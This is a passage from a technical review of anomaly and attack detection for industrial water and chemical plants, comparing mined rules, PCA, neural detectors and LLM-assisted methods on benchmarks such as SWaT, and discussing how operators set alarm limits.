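Some relations are easier to state as if-then rules than as equations. *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection* (Feng, Palleti and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for mining such rules from the historian. The table above lists this method as Invariant.

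Their program first turns each row of data into a list of true statements. For a pump, the statement is "on" or "off". For a sensor, the program models the change between consecutive readings as coming from one of several hidden control states, each with its own typical change and spread, which it estimates statistically. With the flows from the worked example, the level in T101 would change by about +0.49 mm per second when only the valve is open, +0.10 when the pump is also running, −0.39 when only the pump is running, and 0 when nothing flows. Noise of 0.2 mm would make +0.10 and 0 hard to tell apart.

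The program then looks for combinations that always occur together. Let σ(X) be the share of rows in which every statement in X is true. The rule "if X, then Y" qualifies when

σ(X and Y) / σ(X) = 1

The record contains no exceptions. For example, P101 is on whenever T301 is low, T101 is high and valve MV201 is open.

When a rule may have no exceptions, a single faulty row removes a true rule, while a coincidence in a rare situation can pass as a law. Invariant's 182 false alarms on SWaT and 865 on BATADAL suggest that many coincidences get through. Most of the false alarms on SWaT must have been brief, because 97.3% of the moments that Invariant flagged fell within real attacks, but an operator would still have had to respond to each one.

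Hand-written rules can also be wrong. For example, the text of the paper by Feng and colleagues explains that MV101 should open when the level in T101 is low, but the rule printed below it opens the valve when the level is high.

Nijsse and colleagues mine a much smaller set. They designed it to screen the training data that several plants contribute to a shared model, but the same rules could run as a live check. There are two types:

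- A coupling links a device to a flow. When the pump is on, the flow should be near its usual value, and when it is off, the flow should be zero. The program skips the moments when the device is switching.
- A balance links the change in a tank's level over five seconds to the metered flows. The program keeps it only if R² is at least 0.60.

No relation holds exactly, so each rule gets a tolerance from clean data that the program did not use for fitting:

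tolerance = 1.5 × the 99.9th percentile of the residual's size

If 99.9% of the balance residuals for T101 are below 0.8 mm, the tolerance is 1.5 times that, or 1.2 mm. At one row every five seconds, about 17 normal rows a day would exceed 0.8 mm, and the wider tolerance keeps most of them from breaking the rule.

Nijsse and colleagues counted an attack as covered if more than 1% of its rows broke at least one rule. Five rules covered 12 of the 35 attacks they counted on SWaT. After these rules missed a ten-hour attack, the group relaxed the thresholds and got nine rules that covered 20 attacks. The share of normal rows that broke a rule rose only from 0.21% to 0.36%. The second result somewhat overstates how well the method would work in a plant, where the missed attack would not have been available to guide the change in thresholds.

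Coverage depends on what the plant measures. On WADI, nobody meters how much water the simulated consumers draw, so the program found no reliable tank balance, and the seven couplings covered only 3 of 14 attacks. The program found almost nothing in the data from HAI's boiler and turbine. On SWaT, the group left out the chemical analysers because their readings shifted by up to 18 standard deviations between the normal and attack recordings as reagents ran low and probes fouled. The rules therefore cannot check chemical dosing.

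Two of the SWaT rules show why an engineer should read them before use. The first couples P101 to FIT201. An attack broke this coupling when the intruder turned off P101 and the backup pump P102 kept the water flowing, but a planned switch to P102 would also break it. The correct rule is that flow stops when both pumps are off. The second rule, the balance for tank T401, uses only the inflow because the outflow was almost constant during the recording. The fitted constant stands in for the outflow, and it becomes wrong when a worn pump or a new schedule changes that flow.

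### Timing, ranges and rates

A timed automaton describes a process as a set of states, with limits on how long each state lasts. *TABOR* (Lin, Adepu and colleagues, 2018) builds a detector on this idea. The detector cuts each signal into straight segments, such as "rising" or "falling", and learns their order and duration. A Bayesian network, a set of linked probability tables, relates these segments to the actuators, and a further check catches readings that are out of bounds.

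At 0.4 mm per second, the level in T101 falls from 800 to 500 mm in 12.5 minutes if pump P101 runs continuously. An automaton that has learned durations of 12 to 13 minutes would flag a fall that takes 20 minutes. It would also flag a pump that moves 10% less water, because the fall then takes almost 14 minutes. A timing model can give early notice of maintenance problems, but it will raise more alarms as equipment ages. The durations also vary in normal operation because P101 stops and starts according to the level in another tank. TABOR found 55.6% of the SWaT attacks in the re-run and 66.7% in the original publication.

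The TU Delft project *Real-time Intrusion Detection of Cyber Physical Systems* uses a similar combination on SWaT to raise an alarm and locate the abnormal sensor or actuator.

SIMPLE, from the same group as GeCo, detects attacks with four basic checks, including whether a reading stays within the range seen in training and whether it changes faster than it did then. An operator can understand such limits at a glance. SIMPLE found 75% of the attacks on SWaT and 88% on HAI, where it raised half as many false alarms as GeCo. That is impressive for such simple checks, but it also means that many benchmark attacks are crude. A gauge frozen at 790 mm would pass the range and rate checks. Ranges also go out of date when operators change how they run a tank, as they did with T401.

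Engineers can write checks of this kind without any training data. In Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026), *Detect First, Explain Later*, the rules cover four types of relation:

- inflow against the change in tank level
- valve position against flow
- the permitted range of each sensor
- the permitted rate of change

Each rule gives a score for how badly the readings break it, and the detector keeps the worst score over a recent time window. Without this window, detection failed completely. With it, the detector raised 4 false alarms on HAI and 21 on BATADAL, against 328 and 127 for Isolation Forest, a standard statistical method. Someone still has to choose the alarm threshold. Kampourakis and colleagues argue that the work grows with the number of different process types rather than the number of sensors, because an engineer can write one rule for a valve that fills a tank and reuse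 it for every such tank. This seems right for a plant with many similar tanks, but less so where every unit is different.

### Rules from plant documents

The plant's manuals, piping diagrams and device tables already contain much of what an engineer would need to write such rules. *INVARLLM* (Abshari, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses a large language model to draft equations from these documents, then tests the drafts on data.

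The model first lists every device and its label, summarises each process, and groups the readings that should be physically related. For each group it proposes equations without numbers, explains them briefly and cites the page or figure they came from. For T101, one proposal was

rate of change of level = c₁ × inflow + c₂ × outflow

GeCo found the same relation from data alone. Five language models together proposed 80 different equations for SWaT and 74 for WADI.

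Some of the proposed equations were wrong, so the next step scores each one from 0 to 1 by how strongly its two sides depend on each other in the record of normal operation. A clustering program splits the scores into a high and a low group, and the method keeps equations that score above the midpoint between the groups. The tank equation scored 0.56, above the cut-off of about 0.38. The filtering left 38 equations for SWaT and 12 for WADI.

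The filter can also remove correct knowledge. One proposal linked the level in T101 to both pumps, P101 and P102. The data showed no link between P102 and the level, and Abshari and colleagues concluded that P102 was redundant. More likely, P102, the backup pump, did not run during the recording. One of the main advantages of documents over data is that they can describe operating modes missing from the record, so an engineer should look at every rejected equation that involves a backup device.

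Unlike GeCo, the detector refits the coefficients in every time window instead of keeping them fixed. Each window lasts between 10 and 65 minutes, depending on the equation. The detector raises an alarm when the fit suddenly worsens. Slow drift changes the coefficients only slightly, so it causes no alarm. An attack worsens the fit while the window contains both normal and falsified readings.

With that design, once the whole window lies inside an attack, the equation may fit well again with different coefficients, much as nightly refitting hides a leak. During SWaT's ten-hour attack, the alarms came at the beginning and the end but stopped in between. An operator who missed the first alarm would have had no further warning for hours.

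Abshari and colleagues report that the system detected 29 of 36 attacks on SWaT and 13 of 15 on WADI without false alarms, counting an alarm as false only if it overlapped no attack. Measured by individual readings on SWaT, precision was only 42.5%. The system flagged about 4.5 hours of normal operation, mostly just after attacks, because old readings were still in the window. When the group ignored these trailing alarms and counted SWaT's ten-hour attack as fully detected, precision rose to 98.8%. The zero false alarms therefore depend on generous counting, though an operator might well accept a long alarm that starts at the right time. The score that triggers an alarm also compares each window with the average over all windows, which a live system would have to estimate from past data.

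### Recovering the controller's logic

A water balance cannot detect every attack on a tank. If an intruder opens MV101 when T101 is already full, the valve's position is anomalous because the controller should have kept it shut. But FIT101 measures the extra water, so the level rises as the balance predicts until the tank overflows.

The simplest way to check this would be to read the controller's program. Zhou, Sourav and colleagues (2025), in *SRLR*, report from their work with state-owned operators that regulations classify the code as confidential and some of it belongs to vendors who withhold it even from the plant. Their system therefore reconstructs the logic from the controller's inputs and outputs.

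Zhou and colleagues use symbolic regression, which searches for a formula as well as its coefficients. A neural network generates candidate formulas symbol by symbol, a program scores how well each one reproduces the controller's output, and the network adjusts to generate more formulas like the best ones. They add a penalty for long formulas and leave out the worst-fitting data points, which are likely to be outliers. When a controller switches between operating modes, the system looks for a separate formula for each, assuming that a mode lasts for at least several readings.

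In one test, they passed SWaT readings through a known smoothing formula and tested whether the system could recover it. With the length penalty, the system found weights of 0.796, 0.165 and 0.031, close to the correct 0.8, 0.16 and 0.032, with a fit of 0.9959 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Without the penalty, it produced a nested fraction that looked nothing like the original but fit slightly better, at 0.9966. Choosing a formula by error alone can therefore make it harder to read with almost no gain in fit. This problem is less severe in GeCo because its templates are simple.

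On SWaT, the system took about four hours to find 15 rules that held throughout the training data, but some are hard to understand. The rule for the dosing pump P205 cubes a chemical analyser's reading, multiplies it by a flow and subtracts other readings, and the pump should be on when the result is zero or more. An engineer can still make sense of part of it. When the flow is zero, the expression reduces to one analyser's reading minus twice its earlier value, which is normally negative, so the pump stays off, as a dosing pump should. But adding unlike quantities has no physical meaning, and the formula may fail outside the recorded conditions. One of the expert rules for SWaT that Wolsing and colleagues collected instead uses a simple limit on a single analyser for this pump.

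Zhou and colleagues exclude controller logic that depends on a remembered state, and the rule for MV101 is of this kind. Between the Low and High marks, the valve's correct position depends on which mark the level reached last, so the current level alone does not determine it. An engineer would do better to write the rule for a valve like this by hand.

The method also assumes that the sensor readings are genuine. Zhou and colleagues classed 11 of the 36 SWaT attacks as falsifying sensors that have no fixed relation to an actuator. The recovered logic cannot detect these attacks, so the group added range limits, such as 780 to 1,020 mm for LIT301. Delayed readings caused some false alarms, for example when FIT101 responded late to MV101. The false-positive rate was 0.68%, or about ten minutes of false alarms in a normal day. The F1 score on SWaT was 0.83, but the group chose the alarm threshold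 that gave the best score on the test data.

### What each method asks of the engineer

| Method | What the engineer supplies | What there is to check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeCo | Clean record, two alarm settings, computing time | One equation per process value | Slow changes hidden by noise; very large plants |
| Mined if-then rules | Clean record | A long list of rules | Coincidences that look like rules |
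| Mined balances and couplings | Clean record, thresholds for a good fit | A handful of equations | Flows that nobody measures |
| TABOR | Clean record | States and their durations | Timing that changes with wear or demand |
| SIMPLE | Clean record | Limits for each reading | False readings that look plausible |
| Hand-written constraints | Process knowledge, an alarm threshold | The engineer's own rules | Relations that nobody wrote down |
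| InvarLLM | Plant documents, clean record | Equations without fixed numbers | Faults that outlast the time window |
| Symbolic regression | Controller inputs and outputs, grouped by stage | One formula per actuator | Falsified sensors; logic with a memory |

Combining methods makes sense when their weaknesses differ. The water balance for tank T101 detects a frozen level gauge, even though the controller responds correctly to the false reading and shows no sign of trouble. A rule for the valve detects an intruder overfilling the tank, which the balance misses. Both rules fit on one page, and neither needs 46.9 days of computing.

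Whichever method produces the rules, the engineer should mark those that depend on how well a device performs, such as the rule linking pump P101 to its usual flow. If the flow is normally 2.0 m³ per hour and the tolerance is 0.1, that rule will fail once the pump has lost 5% of its output, even though the pump may still be usable for years.

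## Fitting statistical and neural models, and whether they detect more

Each equation or rule described so far covers only a few readings. Statistical and neural models use all of the plant's readings together, so nobody has to choose which relations to model, but their parts are harder to compare with real pipes and pumps. That drawback is acceptable only if these models detect more, and the evidence that they do depends heavily on where researchers ran their tests.

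### Principal component analysis

When a pump speeds up, flow, pressure and motor current rise together, so a few shared patterns explain most of the variation in dozens of sensors. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds those patterns in a normal record. Process engineers had settled on the procedure by the early 1990s, and plants still use it, as Blakely (2026) notes in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*. It works as follows:

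1. Subtract each sensor's mean and divide by its standard deviation, so that all sensors are on the same scale.
2. From the correlations between sensors, calculate the principal components. Each component is a list of weights, one per sensor, called loadings. The first component captures as much of the variation as any single combination can, the next captures as much as possible of the rest, and so on.
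3. Keep the first *k* components, for example enough to explain 95% of the variation.
4. For each new row of readings, multiply every reading by its loading and add up the results. This gives one score, tᵢ, for each component.
5. Rebuild the row from its *k* scores alone.

The engineer then monitors two numbers. Hotelling's T-squared (T²) measures how extreme the row is within the learned pattern. If λᵢ is the variance of score tᵢ in the normal record, then

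T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + tₖ²/λₖ

The squared prediction error (SPE) measures how far the row falls outside the pattern. It is the sum of the squared PCA residuals, which are the differences between each sensor's reading and its rebuilt value.

Suppose the plant adds a second flow meter to the outlet pipe of tank T101, so that meters A and B measure the same water. While the pump runs, both average 2.0 m³ per hour with a standard deviation of 0.1, and their correlation is 0.98. The first principal component is the sum of the two scaled readings divided by √2, and it explains 99% of the variation. The second component, which the model leaves out, is their difference divided by √2 and has a variance of 0.02. In normal operation, T² therefore averages 1 and SPE averages 0.02.

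| Situation | Meter A | Meter B | T² | SPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High flow, meters agree | 2.3 | 2.3 | 9.1 | 0 |
| Meters disagree | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0 | 2.0 |
| B reads 5% low | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

When the meters disagree, each reading is only one standard deviation from its mean, so a limit on either meter alone would not trip. But SPE is 100 times its normal average. In the high-flow case, T² is nine times its average and SPE is zero, which suggests that the pump is working unusually hard and both meters are fine. An operator who sees the two numbers separately knows whether to look for an extreme condition or a broken relation.

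### What an engineer can read from PCA

The loadings show which sensors rise and fall together. The discarded components can be even more informative, because a combination of readings that barely varies is a relation that held throughout the record. In the example, the discarded component amounts to the invariant "A equals B".

With two meters, this is as clear as any handwritten rule. It is harder to interpret in a plant with 50 sensors, because every component mixes all 50 and SPE combines dozens of approximate relations into a single number. An engineer can still check the means, the standard deviations and the loadings of the first few components, and can see how much each sensor contributed to a high SPE, but no single component is likely to correspond to one tank.

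PCA also has trouble with equipment that switches on and off. If P101 runs half the time, with an outflow of 2.0 when on and 0 when off, the average outflow is 1.0. A flow of 1.0 could mean the pump is half blocked, but because it equals the mean, it adds nothing to T². SPE can still detect the fault if the data include the pump's status, because the flow is normally 2.0 when the pump is on. Using a separate PCA model for each operating mode avoids the problem.

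PCA processes each row separately, but the tank's water balance links two successive rows. The usual remedy is to add the previous readings as extra columns. Curved relations are harder to handle, such as flow through a valve, which grows with the square root of the pressure drop. When the pressure drop rises from 0.1 to 0.4 bar, the flow doubles, and a straight line between those two points is about 5% too low in the middle. PCA treats that misfit as ordinary spread, which can hide a meter error of similar size. An engineer who knows about the square root can add it as a column, but otherwise needs a model that can learn curves.

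### How neural detectors form a residual

A neural network is a series of layers, each of which takes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the results. Training adjusts the weights until the output matches data recorded during normal operation. Neural detectors differ mainly in what the output is trained to match.

A forecasting detector predicts each sensor's next reading from recent ones. The residual works as it does with the tank equation. Many of these detectors use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries a running summary of the past from one step to the next. For T101, an LSTM could learn that P101 is about to start because the level in T301 is nearly down to its Low mark, but nobody can find that rule by looking at the weights. An LSTM layer of the size Blakely tested, with 40 internal units and 143 sensors, has about 35,000 weights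 including its output layer. GeCo's equations would need at most five coefficients per sensor, or 715 in total.

A reconstruction detector, usually an autoencoder, compresses a row or short window of readings through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds the input. The residual is the difference between the input and its reconstruction. PCA does the same using only linear relationships, with its scores serving as the middle layer. An autoencoder can also learn curved relationships and, if it takes windows, sequences. If LIT101 freezes at 790 mm while P101 is pumping, the level should fall by about 12 mm in a 30-second window, and a good autoencoder rebuilds a falling line where the gauge shows a flat one. However, a flexible network may also rebuild abnormal readings well, which keeps the residual small.

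Generative detectors are closely related to reconstruction-based ones. A variational autoencoder learns a range of plausible inputs instead of a single reconstruction, so it can estimate how probable a reading is. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces artificial readings and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. According to *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data* (Hartung, Franks and colleagues, 2023), the anomaly score can come from the second network or from the distance to the closest artificial sample.

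Graph detectors add an explicit map of which sensors depend on which. Ailin Deng and Bryan Hooi introduced the best-known one, the Graph Deviation Network (GDN), in 2021. During training, GDN learns a list of numbers for each sensor and connects sensors whose lists are similar. It then forecasts each sensor from its own recent readings and those of its neighbours. An attention mechanism gives each neighbour a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For LIT101, the weights might be 0.5 for the valve MV101, 0.3 for the flow meter FIT201 and 0.2 for the pump.

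Although such a learned graph looks like a piping diagram, an engineer should read it as a list of correlations to check rather than as an explanation. When P101 runs, FIT201 shows flow, so the two carry nearly the same information, and the network can rely on either without losing accuracy. Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, build on GDN with a graph that changes with the situation. They also repeat a warning from the developers of PCGAT, another graph detector, that attention weights learned purely from data need not match the plant's physical relations and can mislead operators.

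### The case for neural detectors

Supporters of neural detectors have good arguments, which Blakely summarises: the detectors need no explicit process model, capture nonlinear and time-dependent behaviour that a fixed projection such as PCA misses, and have scored well on the standard benchmarks. The first point matters most at plants whose physics nobody has written down. Koistinen and colleagues add that fixed models struggle as industrial systems become more complex and change over time.

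Hartung, Franks and colleagues base their case for deep networks partly on progress in image analysis. On a standard image benchmark, the error of the best anomaly detector fell from 35% in 2017, when it used no deep network, to 1% in 2021, when it did. They expected similar gains on sensor data because readings depend on one another over time and deep networks handle such structure well.

Twenty-seven neural detectors were compared on the simulated Tennessee Eastman process, with up to 24 hours of training and evaluation for each. All of them had F1 scores between 0.907 and 0.970. An untrained LSTM autoencoder with random weights scored 0.933 and ranked eleventh, ahead of GDN and 15 others.

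Eight of the detectors, including the untrained one, had the same F1 to four decimal places, 0.9333. A detector that flagged every moment would get this score if 87.5% of the test moments were faulty. The most likely explanation for so many identical scores is that these detectors flagged everything, though Hartung, Franks and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. The simulator's faults begin as steps and last until the end of the run, so they fill most of the test data, and a high F1 there is weak evidence that a detector has learned anything.

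### From the simulator to pilot plants

Real measurements from chemical plants were long unavailable because companies treat them as confidential. In *NoBOOM*, Wagner, Hartung and colleagues (2025) published the first collection of anomaly-detection datasets from real chemical processes. It includes labelled data from a running process at the chemical company BASF and from several laboratory and pilot plants. BASF did not allow the group to share every detail of its process, but for the smaller plants the collection documents the equipment, the operation and each anomaly. The group also checked the data for faults that would be trivial to detect.

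Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, tested 26 neural and four classical detectors on the simulator and on a pilot distillation plant at the Technical University of Munich. The plant has 34 sensors and actuators. The group used three sets of recordings from it, one with water, one with butanol and water, and one with a fuel additive called OME. The anomalies included clogging, overheating, failing instruments and operator errors, some spontaneous and some provoked by the team.

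The average F1 was 0.859 on the simulator and 0.532 on the pilot plant, and no detector exceeded 0.718 on any of the three recordings. Hartung and colleagues give three reasons for the drop:

- Sensor noise was 5 to 20 times higher than in the simulator.
- Faults developed gradually, where the simulator's start as steps.
- The controllers compensated for faults and so partly hid them.

The last of these also applies to a tank. If T101 leaks, the controller still keeps the level between Low and High, and the clearest sign is that MV101 opens more often. A detector that monitors levels but not valves would miss the leak.

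The scores look even weaker when compared with simply flagging every test moment as an anomaly. Anomalies fill 25% of the test moments in the water data, 41% in the butanol data and 36% in the OME data, so flagging everything would score about 0.40, 0.58 and 0.53 under the ordinary F1 formula. The 30 detectors averaged 0.43, 0.54 and 0.63. The comparison is rough, because Hartung and colleagues used a version of F1 that accounts for the length of each event, but it suggests that many of these detectors did little better than flagging everything.

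Whether the neural detectors beat the classical ones depends on how one counts. The paper concludes that they did so consistently, and reports an average F1 of 0.624 for the best neural method against 0.562 for the best classical one. The neural figure combines two methods, LSTM-2S2-P for the water and butanol data and LSTM-VAE for the OME data, whereas the classical figure belongs to a single method. The detailed scores in Hartung and colleagues' *Supporting Information* allow a fairer comparison:

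| Detector | Type | F1, simulator | F1, average of the pilot recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-2S2-P | Neural, forecasting | 0.821 | 0.590 |
| Dense-AE | Neural, reconstruction | 0.878 | 0.564 |
| WMD-AD | Classical | 0.838 | 0.562 |
| LSTM-VAE | Neural, generative | 0.911 | 0.561 |
| PCA | Classical | 0.863 | 0.545 |
| GDN | Neural, graph | 0.874 | 0.532 |
| Anomaly Transformer | Neural, reconstruction | 0.497 | 0.267 |

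With one method per side, the neural lead shrinks from 0.062 to 0.028. The classical family has a larger area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all possible alarm limits at once, at 0.384 against 0.348 to 0.364 for the neural families. An abstract that the group posted with the *Supporting Information* in February 2026 described PCA as often equal to or better than more complex models, which fits these figures better than the June paper's wording.

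Simulator results were also a poor basis for choosing a detector. LSTM-2S2-P had the best average on the pilot plant but ranked 28th of 30 on the simulator.

### The same disturbances on a simulator and a real facility

One weakness of that comparison is that the faults and the plant changed together. Blakely, at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, wrote one set of disturbances and applied it to both the Tennessee Eastman simulator, which has 53 channels, and a real test loop with 143 channels at a facility that works with liquid sodium. Blakely altered chosen channels in recordings of normal operation to imitate an attack, then checked whether detectors trained on the unaltered recordings flagged the altered moments.

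The 11 detectors fall into four families:

- classical: Hotelling's T², PCA reconstruction, isolation forest, and change-point detection, which scores how fast readings change
- neural: an autoencoder and an LSTM forecaster
- dependency: a Bayesian network and a check for broken correlations
- causal: three methods that infer which channels drive which

Each of the nine disturbances had four severity levels. Blakely's main results are for the second level, where changes can be larger than anything in the records but stay inside each channel's permitted range, so an ordinary limit alarm does not trip.

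Blakely also fixed the false-positive rate in advance, at 0.1%. With one decision every 30 seconds, a detector makes 2,880 decisions a day, so 0.1% means about three false alarms a day and 1% would mean 29. The table gives the share of disturbed moments flagged by the best detector in each family, first on the simulator and then on the real facility. Two disturbances could not be simulated because they need equipment that the simulated plant lacks. The table leaves out the ninth disturbance, a replay of old readings, because every family's rate was zero on both processes.

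| Disturbance | Classical | Neural | Dependency | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several temperature sensors shifted together | – / 1.00 | – / 0.12 | – / 0.02 | – / 1.00 |
| Artificial oscillation in flow | 1.00 / 0.06 | 0.34 / 0.01 | 0.84 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.04 |
| Small setpoint changes that resemble an operator's | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.01 / 0.12 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.65 |
| Control loop driven towards instability | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.01 | 0.95 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
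| Linked channels moved consistently | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.41 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.02 | 0.83 / 0.09 |
| Sensors pinned at an implausible value | – / 1.00 | – / 0.10 | – / 0.02 | – / 0.00 |
| Growing noise and loss of precision | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.79 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.07 |
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.10 | 1.00 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.17 |

On the simulator, the classical family detected every disturbed moment in six of the seven disturbances, and the neural family did well on two. On the real facility, the classical family did well on every disturbance except flow oscillation and replay. The best neural result was 0.12. No detector caught the replay, which is unsurprising because replayed readings are genuine past readings.

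"Sensor drift" in this table is much faster than the ageing of a gauge. At the second severity level, a channel can drift as fast as the fastest change in its normal record. For LIT101 that would be roughly half a millimetre per second, compared with 1 mm a day for a gauge losing its calibration. So the 1.00 for classical methods is not evidence that they can detect ageing.

The rates for single moments also understate how useful an operator might find the neural detectors. A disturbance that lasts an hour covers 120 moments, so a detector that flags 12% of them raises about 14 flags in that hour. Normal operation produces one flag every eight hours on average, so an operator would probably notice the difference. A detector that flags only 1% or 2% of the moments would raise one or two flags in the hour, which are easy to dismiss.

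The choice of measure matters just as much. Many published comparisons report AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random disturbed moment above a random normal one. For the pinned sensors, the autoencoder had an AUC of 0.965. Yet with the alarm limit set for three false alarms a day, the best neural detector flagged only 10% of the disturbed moments at the second severity level.

The detectors' rankings transferred between the two processes better than their detection rates did. Blakely compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, tau was 0.54, so about 22% of detector pairs swapped places. The correlation was positive at every false-positive rate tested, but it was no longer statistically significant when Blakely pooled the data differently. A simulator can therefore help to draw up a shortlist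 of detectors, but its detection rates are not reliable enough to put in a purchase contract.

The table does not settle whether neural networks detect more than classical models. Blakely chose the neural settings once, without tuning. The autoencoder had to compress 143 channels into four numbers, whereas PCA could keep as many components as it needed to explain 95% of the variation. Comparing the best of four classical detectors with the best of two neural ones favours the classical side, and neither neural detector was a recent design such as GDN. The disturbances are edits to recorded data, so no controller reacted to them. Blakely also tested on the same period that the detectors had trained on, so the study does not measure how well any of them works as the plant ages.

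Tuning may explain much of the disagreement with Hartung and colleagues, who gave each method up to 24 hours and found that neural methods scored slightly higher on F1. Results on SWaT are also mixed. With clean training data, an LSTM autoencoder beat PCA in tests by Ozbek and colleagues, but GeCo detected more attacks than the neural network Seq2SeqNN and raised far fewer false alarms than the neural detectors that Shi and colleagues tested. Carefully tuned neural detectors can slightly outperform simple ones, but none of these studies shows a large and reliable advantage on real plants.

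Blakely's results support combining detectors, especially ones that measure different things. Change-point detection was no better than chance when an attacker shifted linked channels by a constant, for the same reason that the water balance misses a constant offset in LIT101. Another classical detector caught the shift completely. Change-point detection also missed the pinned sensors, whose readings stop changing, while PCA, which compares levels, separated them perfectly from normal readings.

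### Language models as detectors

Large language models (LLMs) learn from text that includes descriptions of pumps and tanks, so they might detect abnormal readings without any training on the plant. Lenz, Raab and colleagues (2026) at RWTH Aachen University tested this on SWaT in *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS*, aiming for a single detector that covers network traffic and process data and needs no manual settings. Processing data from the whole plant at once needed more than their 96 GB of graphics memory. When they gave the model one stage at a time, it raised alarms almost constantly, so the attacks did not stand out. The only exception was the fifth stage, where readings vary little. They also could not work out why the detector raised its alarms.

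Lenz and colleagues do not name the model, so it is unclear whether a stronger one would have coped, but the task itself is probably part of the difficulty. MIT EECS's *MIT researchers use large language models to flag problems in complex systems* describes tests of two approaches. Asking the LLM directly which values were anomalous produced many false positives. Having it forecast the next value, then comparing the forecast with the measurement, worked better. This is the usual residual method with a forecaster that needs an unusual amount of compute.

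Some networks are pretrained on time series instead of text. *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) applies one of these, TimesFM, to SWaT without any further training. TimesFM handles one series at a time, so a later step has to combine its outputs. This is a serious limitation for the tank, because a level frozen at 790 mm is suspicious only when compared with the flows.

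*Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (2026) instead uses stronger LLMs, including Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.6 Terra, to write short detector programs that people can read. On SWaT, the program from GPT 5.6 Terra scored 81.4 out of 100 on one metric, ahead of 77.9 for the one from Opus 4.8, but it scored only 45.6 and 54.1 on two other metrics. A plant can run such a program without an LLM, and an engineer can review the code before it goes live.

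An LLM can also check another detector's output. *An Explainable LLM Agent Layer for Open-World Anomaly Detection in Oil Wells* (2026) describes a set-up in which Qwen 3.5 receives summaries calculated from the sensor data, never the raw readings, and confirms or rejects an existing system's classifications. Its precision was 91%. When Qwen classified events on its own, however, its first choice was right in only 7% of cases for one type of event with an ambiguous sensor pattern. For monitoring tank T101, an LLM is therefore more useful for drafting rules and reviewing alarms than for watching the readings every second.

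### When a neural model is worth its opacity

One equation and a few rules describe tank T101, and an engineer can check all of them with a tape measure and the piping diagram, so the tank does not need a neural detector. The same is true of most storage, pumping and distribution equipment.

Neural detectors are most likely to help with processes that rarely settle, such as chemical reactors with frequent start-ups or plants that switch between products. The normal relations in these processes keep changing, so a single PCA pattern fits them badly. Blakely expects neural detectors to do better there, but 96.4% of the segments in the sodium record were steady operation, so the study could not test this. Hartung and colleagues removed start-ups and shutdowns from their data, so their benchmark cannot test it either.

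A plant can test on its own records whether neural models detect more. The engineer copies a held-out stretch of normal data and inserts disturbances, such as an offset, a slow ramp, a frozen value and a replay. The engineer then sets each detector's alarm limit to allow the same number of false alarms per day, and compares how many disturbances each one catches and how quickly. PCA and the readable rules should be included, since they are easy to fit. Repeating the test on records from several months later shows which detectors now raise more false alarms.

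The neural model has to outperform the readable detector by enough to justify its upkeep. Blakely points out that a detector moved to a new process needs retraining and, in safety-critical industries, requalification. Operators also need another way to find out why the neural model raised an alarm. If the neural model does better on only a few kinds of disturbance, the plant can run both and give the neural alarms a lower priority, so that an operator investigates them but nobody stops a pump because of a neural score alone.

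## Setting the alarm limit and testing it at a rate staff can handle

Any model a plant chooses turns readings into a score, and the plant must set the limit above which that score triggers an alarm. A lower limit catches more faults but interrupts operators more often. It makes sense to start from the number of alarms the control room can handle, because staff soon ignore a detector that raises more.

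### The alarm budget

The process industries work from three documents on alarms. ISA-18.2 is the American standard, and IEC 62682 is the international one, which HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists as relevant good practice. The third, EEMUA 191, is a guide from an association of companies that use engineering equipment. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is its fourth edition. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects the main targets from all three:

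| Measure, per operator console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in a flood (more alarms than the operator can manage) | under 1% | more than 2.5% |

One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day. An operator needs ten minutes, on average, to assess a situation, act and see the process respond. Hollifield, in *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates*, calls about 150 alarms a day acceptable and about 300 the most one person can manage. The Safety Centre adds that the targets suit large plants with a central control room and that smaller plants may need their own.

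These figures cover every alarm on the console, so a new detector can add only as many alarms as the existing ones leave room for, which is often none. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares EEMUA's 144 a day with actual averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. In Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, 37 consoles averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation, or about 330 a day. These averages are old, but a plant can count its own alarms in an afternoon and should do so before buying a detector.

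Detector alarms also take longer to handle than most. Hollifield gives the example of a high-level alarm on a tank with three inlets and three outlets. The operator has to compare six flows with what they should be at that moment, and might manage only a few such alarms in an hour. An alarm such as "Pump 412 has stopped" takes far less time. An alarm that the level in T101 disagrees with its flows is also slow to handle, because the cause could be the gauge, either flow meter or a leak.

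A maximum of about five detector alarms a day for the whole plant is a reasonable starting point. Blakely treats three a day as a small but debatable load and leaves the decision to the site. Some sites want far fewer, and Koistinen and colleagues cite a view that even one false alarm in six months can be too many.

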